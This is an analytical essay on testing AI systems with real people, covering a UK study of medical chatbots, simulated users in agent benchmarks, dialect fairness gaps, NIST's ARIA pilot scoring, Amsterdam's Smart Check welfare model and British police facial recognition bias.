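The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and assigned each to one of four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot built on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), without knowing which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Most people did two scenarios, and each group produced 600 answers. The team also gave the full text of every scenario directly to the models.

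| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

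On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, the control group did so in 47%, more often than any group with a chatbot. All four groups chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% probably overstates how much accuracy was lost when people used the models. There was no penalty for naming wrong conditions, so a longer list was more likely to include a right one. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model answering the same question would probably name more. The choice of a course of action allows a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one of five options. On that question, the models alone averaged 56.3%, at least 12 percentage points more than people using them, though the difference for Llama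 3 could be due to chance.

The comparison with the control group is the one that matters to a health service deciding whether to offer such a chatbot. People who used a chatbot were no better at choosing what to do than the control group, who used their usual methods, and they named relevant conditions less often. This does not show that a chatbot is worse than no help at all, because the control group could search the internet.

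### Where the right answers went

Each model mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation with users than when it was given the full scenario. The rate fell by 29 percentage points for GPT-4o, 32 for Llama 3 and 18 for Command R+. Command R+ had the lowest rate when given the full scenario and the highest in conversation, although the differences between models in conversation were small compared with their margins of error.

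The likely cause is that users didn't give the models all the facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user added more symptoms later. One user with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

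Small differences in wording also mattered. Two users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the user who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly.

The larger drop in accuracy came after the model had given a right answer. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of its users' final answers contained one. Users must therefore have left out a relevant condition in at least 47% of the conversations where GPT-4o had mentioned one, and this minimum is slightly higher for the other two models.

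Users had trouble telling right suggestions from wrong ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those suggestions were right. Of the conditions users put in their final answers, 38.7% were right, which is little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. One user explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

A developer could work on both problems by training the model to ask questions as a doctor does and to commit to its best answer. Neither problem would have shown up in a test that gave the model the whole scenario.

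Asking users their opinion would not have revealed the problems either. People who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group but were more willing to recommend chatbots for medical questions. In a very small study, *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the models, while the laypeople gave all three similar ratings.

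### Newer models and other users

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models were out of date when the paper came out in February 2026. Newer models would probably do better when tested without users, and those that ask more questions might also get more information from users, but the study cannot show how large either improvement would be.

*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial registered by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, may be the most direct follow-up. It compared an AI chatbot with ordinary internet search on written medical cases and finished in July 2025. It had 6,360 participants, about five times as many as the British study, so it could detect much smaller effects.

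A recent test suggests that newer products still make serious errors. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test in which researchers gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. No real users took part, so the test doesn't show whether people's own accounts of their symptoms would have produced better or worse advice.

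The users' skill may matter as much as the model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 medical students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model were right, compared with none of those without it.

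This result is consistent with the British one. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can judge whether a suggested diagnosis fits, so they can avoid both problems that Bean and colleagues found. The cases were also hard enough that the students needed help. A hospital could reasonably expect a chatbot to help its junior doctors but doubt that it would help patients at home.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

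Controlled studies are slow and expensive, so a cheaper test that could predict their results would be useful. Bean and colleagues tried two such tests. They had preregistered their study with people, but added these comparisons afterwards.

They started with 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark. For each model and scenario, the team compared the exam score with the score of people using that model. The scores were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Some scenarios had few matching questions, only six for tinnitus and ten for bleeding around the brain, and the resulting noise would make any real correlation look weaker. Even so, a health service could not have used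 the exam scores to identify the scenarios in which its patients would do badly.

The other test replaced the participants with a language model. GPT-4o received a scenario, played the patient, talked to each chatbot and answered the two questions. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, better than real people on both. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

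Simulations only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. On scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, real people using GPT-4o chose the right course of action about 3 points more often. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores were unrelated.

### Simulated customers

Developers often use simulated people to test agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. In τ-bench, a popular test, a language model plays a customer who wants to return a purchase or change a flight. The agent talks to the customer and updates a database, and a program checks whether the final database is correct.

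Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, put 451 real people in the customer's place on 165 tasks and kept the agent and the scoring the same. They then measured how closely 31 simulators resembled these people. For each habit, such as being polite or repeating oneself, they compared its frequency among simulated customers, *M*, with its frequency among real ones, *H*:

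agreement = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

If 39.2% of a simulator's messages are polite and 19.9% of real customers' messages are, the agreement score is 67. The overall index averages six scores: four for behaviour in conversation, one for how well the agent's success rates match, and one for how well ratings of the agent match. The best simulator scored 76.0, while a comparison of real people with other real people scored 92.7.

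The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course without complaining. This inflated the agent's success rate. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers, except within OpenAI's GPT series, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

The choice of simulator also affects the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent, built on GPT-4o, with four different models playing the customer. The agent's success rate on the shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, so two companies using different simulators could report noticeably different scores for the same agent.

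The team then had real people do 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, which the team had set by running each task five times with a simulated customer. People in the United States succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated customer had never succeeded, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five.

Only the result for the middling tasks is strong evidence against the simulator. A task that fails five times in a row may still have a fair chance of success on the next try, so the success rate on the hardest tasks would probably rise somewhat even if the simulated customer behaved exactly like a person. This does not explain why the success rate on the middling tasks fell from 60% to 39.0%.

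Simulated and real conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and attributed 49% of the failures with simulated customers to the agent alone, compared with only 24% of those with real customers. Most of the other failures with real customers came from something the customer did, such as leaving a request ambiguous or following only part of the instructions. A developer who relied on simulation would learn about the agent's mistakes but little about its trouble with unclear requests.

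### Fairness between active users

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced the term "first-person fairness" for fairness between active users. The researchers sent ChatGPT the same requests under names that suggest different genders or races, and had a language model compare the answers. They found that fewer than 1% of the differences between answers reflected a harmful stereotype. Stereotypes were more common in open-ended tasks such as writing a story.

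This matched-pair test can show whether a chatbot treats people differently because of their names. But real users also differ in what they write, and a chatbot unaffected by names may still interpret some users' messages less accurately than others'.

The study by Seshadri and colleagues captures those differences, because participants wrote their own messages. In the United States, the team recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Everyone had the same agent and drew tasks from the same pool. These are the shares of tasks that succeeded:

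| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35 to 54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% |

The overall gap of 11 points remained statistically significant after the team adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was widest among the oldest participants, but its size there is uncertain because that group included only 22 dialect speakers. Most commonly, the agent failed by taking the right action with the wrong details, such as returning the wrong item. This happened in 39.0% of the dialect speakers' tasks and 25.2% of the other group's.

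The cause could be the dialect itself or some other difference in how the two groups wrote or followed the instructions. To find out, researchers could rewrite one group's messages in the other dialect and send them to the agent again. Knowing the cause would help a developer fix the problem, but the customers in the study were worse off whatever the cause was.

Young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. The study had about 40 people per group, so it could easily have missed a gap of a few points.

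Testing with simulated customers alone would have missed much of this. Across the six levels of difficulty, simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was therefore least accurate for the group the agent served worst. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling the simulated customers to be less polite reduced the difference for some groups, so better instructions can help a little.

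The test of ChatGPT Health found a similar contrast between who users are and how they write. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports that the patient's race and gender did not typically change the chatbot's advice. But patients who played down their symptoms, or mentioned relatives or friends who did, were more likely to be advised to seek less urgent care. This would be a fairness problem if one group played down their symptoms more often than others, but the test cannot show whether any group does, because the researchers wrote the cases themselves.

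### The ARIA pilot

Most of these studies compare one kind of test with another, but NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) tries to combine several. Under NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), each application goes through model testing to confirm what it can do, red teaming to try to make it fail, and field testing to observe ordinary use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications planned trips or meals, or discussed television series without giving away the plot.

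NIST's (2025) published materials show how the three tests differ for a meal planner. Model testing used scripted requests for hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, then for versions that would suit a vegetarian or someone with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to make the application suggest food that broke a user's dietary restrictions. Field testers spent as long as they liked planning a meal to suit their own needs or tastes, then filled in a questionnaire.

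Field testing in the pilot was still a controlled study, since the testers worked from NIST's instructions. The pilot can show whether different tests of an application give consistent results, but it can't show whether the application helps anyone, because no group did the same tasks without it.

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how NIST turns the results into a tree of scores. Every score runs from 0 to 10, and higher means more risk. The calculation works upwards from single answers:

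1. For each question, combine the answers from all conversations in that test. Trained annotators answer some questions and the testers answer others.
2. Average the annotators' questions into one score. Do the same for the testers' questions, but use the median for field testers.
3. Average those two scores to get the score for the test. Model testing has only the annotators' score, since no person used the application.
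4. Take the highest of the three test scores as the overall score.

NIST published three examples, all of which address only the risk that the application is invalid or unreliable. The pilot produced no score for fairness.

| | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
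| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The travel planner looked almost free of problems in model testing but worse in field testing, while the meal planner looked bad in model testing but much better in field testing. Because the results shifted in opposite directions, these examples suggest that a buyer could not apply a fixed correction to model testing scores to predict field results.

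Some of the disagreement could come from the scoring, because field testing includes questions that model testing leaves out. One of these, about information of little value, scored between 7.41 and 7.42 for all three applications, so it raised every field score without distinguishing between them. But averaging only the five questions that annotators answered in both tests gives field scores of 2.13 for the travel planner, 2.88 for the television guide and 2.84 for the meal planner, so the reversal remains.

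The same calculation helps explain the meal planner's result. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that field testers may have missed faults that annotators noticed in model testing, that the model may handle scripted questions badly, or that the script may not resemble real use. The field score of 2.84 comes entirely from annotators, so faults missed by testers cannot explain the gap. The other two explanations remain possible, and either would mean that the script poorly predicted what people would experience.

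The overall score depends heavily on the rules for combining scores. It is the highest of the test scores, so the meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from a short script that one engineer would typically have run. This rule suits a cautious organisation that doesn't want good results in one test to cancel bad results in another, but it also means that the least realistic test can determine the overall score. The television guide's 4.29 depends on taking the median of the field testers' answers. With the mean, its field score would be 3.46, and its overall score would be 3.55, from red teaming.

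The samples were small, with 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and the scores have no margins of error. Greenberg and colleagues therefore warn against using the scores to rank the applications, which also did different tasks. In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of such an evaluation. The programme is meant for research, and NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that it is not for oversight or certification.

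### Rare harms, long use and other people

A study with a few hundred conversations per system will usually miss rare harms. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, a group of 600 conversations, as in the British study, has about a 6% chance of including at least one such case. If the researchers see none, they can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 0.5%, or one in 200. At a million conversations a day, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 100 conversations with dangerous advice.

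Researchers also can't put participants in danger, so Bean and colleagues used written scenarios. They acknowledge that their participants did not feel the urgency and stress of a real illness. A frightened patient might describe symptoms less clearly, or might take more care than a participant paid £2.25 for a survey.

Most participants in that study did two scenarios in one sitting. Over months of use, people might learn to give a chatbot fuller information, or come to trust it too much. *More than Decision Support* (2026) shows one way to study such changes. Each day, patients reported which chatbots they consulted, what the chatbots and their doctors told them, and how the advice differed. Such a diary follows real illnesses, but cannot by itself show what the patients would have done without a chatbot.

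Even for single decisions, researchers often don't observe what people go on to do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that studies of whether people follow a chatbot's medical advice relied largely on what participants said they intended to do.

Controlled studies with people who use the system also leave out effects on people who don't. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, distinguish a system's immediate outputs from its "second-order" effects, the longer-term consequences of its use. For example, if chatbots sent many more people to emergency departments, other patients would wait longer. Bean and colleagues did not find that chatbot users chose significantly more urgent care than the control group, but participants only gave their answers on a form, so the study could not measure effects on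 other patients.

Sometimes the person most at risk is a passive user. When a parent asks a chatbot about a child's fever, the study would record the parent's choice but not the child's recovery. Similarly, researchers could give DWP caseworkers invented requests for advances, with and without the model's referrals, and count the wrong decisions. This would show how the tool affects caseworkers, but not what happens to claimants who go without money while waiting for a decision.

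## Field trials and audits of systems applied to people who did not choose them

Passive users, who did not choose the system applied to them, are harder to study than chatbot users, whom researchers can recruit, observe and interview. A welfare applicant may never learn that a model scored the application, and someone whose old custody photograph comes up in a police search is usually not told. People who don't know about a system can't complain about it or correct its mistakes, and researchers have no obvious way to find them.

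Active users also leave evidence of a system's errors. If a chatbot misreads a question, the user asks again, and the provider can count the repeats. When a system wrongly flags someone who isn't using it, the error leaves at most an entry in the deployer's files. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises a November 2026 report by the police inspectorate for England and Wales. The inspectors found that police did not always log their face searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why.

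Some passive users learn of an error because it disrupts their day. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that live police cameras in London misidentified Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime. He says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was, and he is suing the Metropolitan Police. A single case cannot establish how often such errors happen.

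To measure how often a system errs, a researcher needs the deployer's records, which privacy law usually keeps from outsiders. Even those records rarely contain the correct answer for people the system did not select. Many deployers have never checked their own systems. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam tested its model and disclosed the results, so its failed attempt is unusually well documented.

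### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every application for welfare and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures a city official gave for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to replace the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those investigations.

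The people the system would score had some say in its design through the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates. The council persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop the experiment altogether, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

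Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier claims. It left out gender and nationality, and the designers tried to avoid inputs that might act as proxies for them, such as postal codes. The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type that lets staff see how each input affects the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

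The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. It admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had judged one group more harshly, the model would have learned to do the same. The training cases were also unlike ordinary applications. More than half were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

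### Choosing what to equalise

The first version of the model looked unfair or fair depending on the measure. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for it:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the four measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse on precision, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected precision because it saw it as a measure of the model's efficiency more than of its effect on vulnerable groups.

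Before using the model on live applications, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This is a good way to test a system on people who did not choose it, since nobody loses money or gets a home visit because of an error. The city found that the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

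The city also tested its own caseworkers for bias in the same way, which few deployers do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model's bias by nationality, the city changed how much each training case counted. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases carry the label. If each labelled non-Western case counts as 5/6 of a case and each labelled Western case counts as 1.25 cases, the labelled cases in each group add up to 50. The two weights are swapped for unlabelled cases. An input common among non-Western applicants then no longer raises the score merely because more of those applicants had the label.

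After this reweighting, the two groups had almost the same false positive share. The model also seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gaps had grown in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and in false positive rate between full-time parents and everyone else. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model balanced by nationality could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

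### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 incoming applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at picking out applications that deserved scrutiny. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of both earlier biases.

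Accounts of the pilot differ on whether it had a control group. Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city had nothing to compare it with. The city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, fits the second account. It describes a plan in which the model labelled each application first and staff then checked the ones it had flagged. If the city had randomly assigned half of the applications to caseworkers instead, it could have compared the two processes over the same months and on the same kinds of applicant.

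The sources also give different dates for the project's end. The register lists September 2023 as the end date for the algorithm, and Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the decision in the fall of 2024, "nearly a year" after the journalists began reporting. They had begun with a records request in January 2023, so 2024 is almost certainly a mistake for 2023.

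The city went back to its caseworkers, whose bias against women and Dutch nationals it had already measured. It promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

### Why the bias reversed

The training data probably explain why the model flagged so many people. Suppose the scores were accurate probabilities on the training data, where about half the cases deserved investigation. If only 7% of live applications do, an application that scores 0.56 has just a 9% chance of deserving investigation. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

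The change in base rate does not explain the reversal by nationality. In the first model's figures, dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate shows that 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not deserve investigation. If the city balanced the new model on similar data, equal false positive shares meant that the false positive rate was still about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones. Most live applicants deserve no investigation, so their false positive share is close to their false positive rate. The model would therefore be expected to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones in the pilot. For base rates alone to cancel this bias, at least 24% of non-Dutch applicants would have had to deserve investigation, even if no Dutch ones did.

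Subjective labels are a more promising explanation. In the pilot, the groups that the model wrongly flagged more often were also the ones that caseworkers had wrongly flagged more often. Investigators may have found fault less readily with women and Dutch nationals, or those applicants may have made fewer mistakes. Either way, screening that flagged all groups at the same rate would have produced more wrong flags for them. The city could have tested how far the labels depended on the investigator by having two investigators judge the same applications separately.

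The reweighting may also have overcorrected. It relies on how the inputs related to nationality in past cases, and that relation could have been different among people who applied in 2023. Similarly, the chest X-ray models that are fairest at one hospital are often not the fairest at another.

Finally, the 22% difference between the sexes could be due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, it would be statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged about a fifth of all applicants. The first model's false positive rates were high enough for that. But in the pilot, the model would have had to flag roughly a third of all applicants to make that many errors, because its flags were right about as often as caseworkers' flags. Caseworkers flagged 7%, and neither account describes so large an increase.

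Chance therefore remains a plausible explanation for the gap between women and men. Lighthouse Reports published the counts for each group with its code, so anyone could calculate the exact margin of error. If the model wrongly flagged about 8% of applicants, the city would have needed about 9,000 applications for an 80% chance of detecting a 22% difference. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought the total to about 8,000 applications.

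Groot Wassink still had a reason to stop testing. De Koning said that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, and continuing would have meant more needless investigations of real applicants. The model had also failed at its main purpose of reducing the number of people investigated.

### Auditing by sending code to the data holder

European data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records with the journalists at Lighthouse Reports. The journalists therefore wrote the tests, and city officials ran the code on the real records and returned only totals. The totals were the numbers of right and wrong flags and passes for groups defined by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood, and they covered the training and test data, the trial without consequences and the live pilot.

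This arrangement let outsiders investigate questions that the deployer had not. The journalists found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, and the city told them that its own bias analysis had not considered parenthood.

The method relies on trusting the deployer, who could send back false totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, and its results largely matched the city's internal reports. A more practical problem was that the city could not recreate its split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from its earlier bias report by more than rounding would explain. An auditor also can't answer de Zwart's question about migrant women from totals for one characteristic at a time, and would have to request that combination specifically. Smaller groups make the result less certain and increase the risk of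 identifying someone.

### Searching for a face in police files

British police have used a face search for more than ten years, but the public learned about its bias only in December 2025. The search runs on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and software made by Cognitec returns the most similar photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month.

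The passive users most at risk are the people in the database, because a false match can make one of them a suspect. It does not directly affect the unknown person in the submitted picture. The inspectors found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so some people in the database should not be there.

In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, the government's measurement laboratory, tested the software with photographs of 401 people who had agreed to take part, mostly actors and extras along with some police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. When the person was in the database and the laboratory set no threshold for the match score, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

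The laboratory then searched for people who were not in the database. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return at least one stranger above the threshold:

| Threshold | Right person found | False positive identification rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
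| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches, but it found 98% of the Asian people it should have found and only 87% of the Black people. At 0.8, it missed very few people in any group, but false matches were much more common for some groups than others. The false match rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

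Lowering the threshold further makes the bias look smaller as a ratio but larger as a difference. As the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.7, the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate falls from more than 100 to about 4, while the difference rises from 5 percentage points to 39. The ratio at 0.8 is unreliable because the standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself, which happens when a single person accounts for all the false matches. The difference in percentage points is a better guide to how many people could come under suspicion.

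The results also depend on whom the police search for. False matches mostly resemble the person in the submitted picture, so more searches for white men mean more false matches among white men. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.7, assuming that police searched for each group in proportion to its share of national arrests. Black women account for 1% of those arrests but made up 9% of the wrong people at the top of the list, while white men account for 69% of arrests and made up 29% of the wrong people. If police searched for every group equally often, Black women would make up 37%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

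None of these rates applies directly to the real database, which holds about 100 times as many photographs. If every photograph added the same independent chance of a false match, a rate of 0.2% in the test would become roughly 19% in the real database. The laboratory's pictures were also sharp and well framed, unlike many security camera images.

### A threshold raised and lowered again

The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. It ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Wilding and Boffey obtained documents showing that the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

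At 25,000 searches a month, this would mean a drop from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7 in 100 correct matches. The drop in real searches may be much larger because most of the lost leads pointed to the wrong people. Blurred or badly lit pictures also produce lower scores, so the higher threshold may have removed many correct matches too.

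Picture quality can matter this much. Poor images kept matches in Scotland to 2%, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. To find out which explanation was right, the police could have checked a few hundred searches that produced a match only at the lower threshold and counted how many led to the right person. Without such a check, the fall from 56% to 14% shows how much the threshold affected officers' work, but not how many useful leads they lost.

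The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which threshold is in use. According to the ministry's summary, the chance of finding a person who is in the database is over 99% "at the operational setting". This is a clue to the threshold, because in the laboratory's test the chance was that high only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

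### The official reply and what followed

The Home Office replied that the software makes no decisions. Police treat a match as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator and an investigating officer both look at the pictures, and police must find other evidence before acting. The ministry had also bought a new algorithm that has no significant variation between groups at some settings, and planned to test it in early 2026. It asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces were using the existing algorithm.

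The laboratory's test did not cover whether the human checks work. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from these searches. This is weak evidence that the checks protect people, because nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. The inspectors later found cases in which officers relied on a possible match without checking it enough.

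The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had not known about the bias either, although it had been in regular contact with the ministry and the police. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO said it was "disappointing" that nobody had told it earlier.

The police were also using old software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the database ran version 5.5 when version 5.9 was current, and Cognitec said its later versions were much less biased. The laboratory's test was valuable because it examined the version in service. A buyer who looked up a recent benchmark of Cognitec's newest algorithm would have learned little about the one the police were using.

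The replacement has been slow. The Home Office chose Idemia's algorithm for a new national face-matching service, but the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), published in November, reports that attempts to modernise the Police National Database had been abandoned because they failed to meet standards of time, cost and quality. That month the inspectors found that the existing algorithm still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often. Of the 291,341 searches they counted in the year to March 2026, 74% returned a possible match. If this figure is comparable with the earlier 56%, a larger share of searches returned possible matches than before the threshold was raised. On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans for a new law and oversight body in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026).

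### Recruits in a real crowd

Essex Police uses cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist of people who are wanted or missing. If a wanted person walks past and the software raises no alert, the force has no record of the failure.

University of Cambridge researchers avoided this problem by placing nearly 200 recruits in the crowd to test the cameras during a real Essex Police deployment, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. The cameras correctly identified about half of those on the watchlist. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that the cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other ethnic groups.

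This bias differs from the one in the Police National Database. The cameras were better at recognising Black people on the watchlist than white people on it. They did not mistakenly pick out more innocent Black people, so a force that looked only at false alerts would have missed this bias.

Essex Police paused its deployments and waited for a second study. The National Physical Laboratory had tested the same supplier's software on footage recorded during police operations in 2022. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that in the laboratory's test the software found 89% of people on the watchlist and gave a false alert for about one in 5,700 other faces. The laboratory also found that the software was best at identifying Black men, but the difference was not statistically significant.

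Street conditions could account for part of the gap between 89% and about half. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) notes that both studies found the surroundings affected how well the software identified people, and footage from other places cannot reproduce the light and camera angles of a particular Essex street. But recorded footage let the laboratory test the same crowd against watchlists of 1,800, 18,000 and 180,000 people and try different thresholds without officers stopping anybody, which would be impractical in the street.

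Essex Police used both studies to choose its threshold. Paul Taylor, the national Police Chief Scientific Adviser, told the force that lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would identify 1.7% more people but might not be worth the extra false alarms. The force chose 55, where the laboratory had found no statistically significant bias, and resumed deployments in April 2026. It also examined its past alerts, interventions and arrests and found no disparity between groups. That check could not have detected the bias that Cambridge found, because the records leave out everyone the cameras missed.

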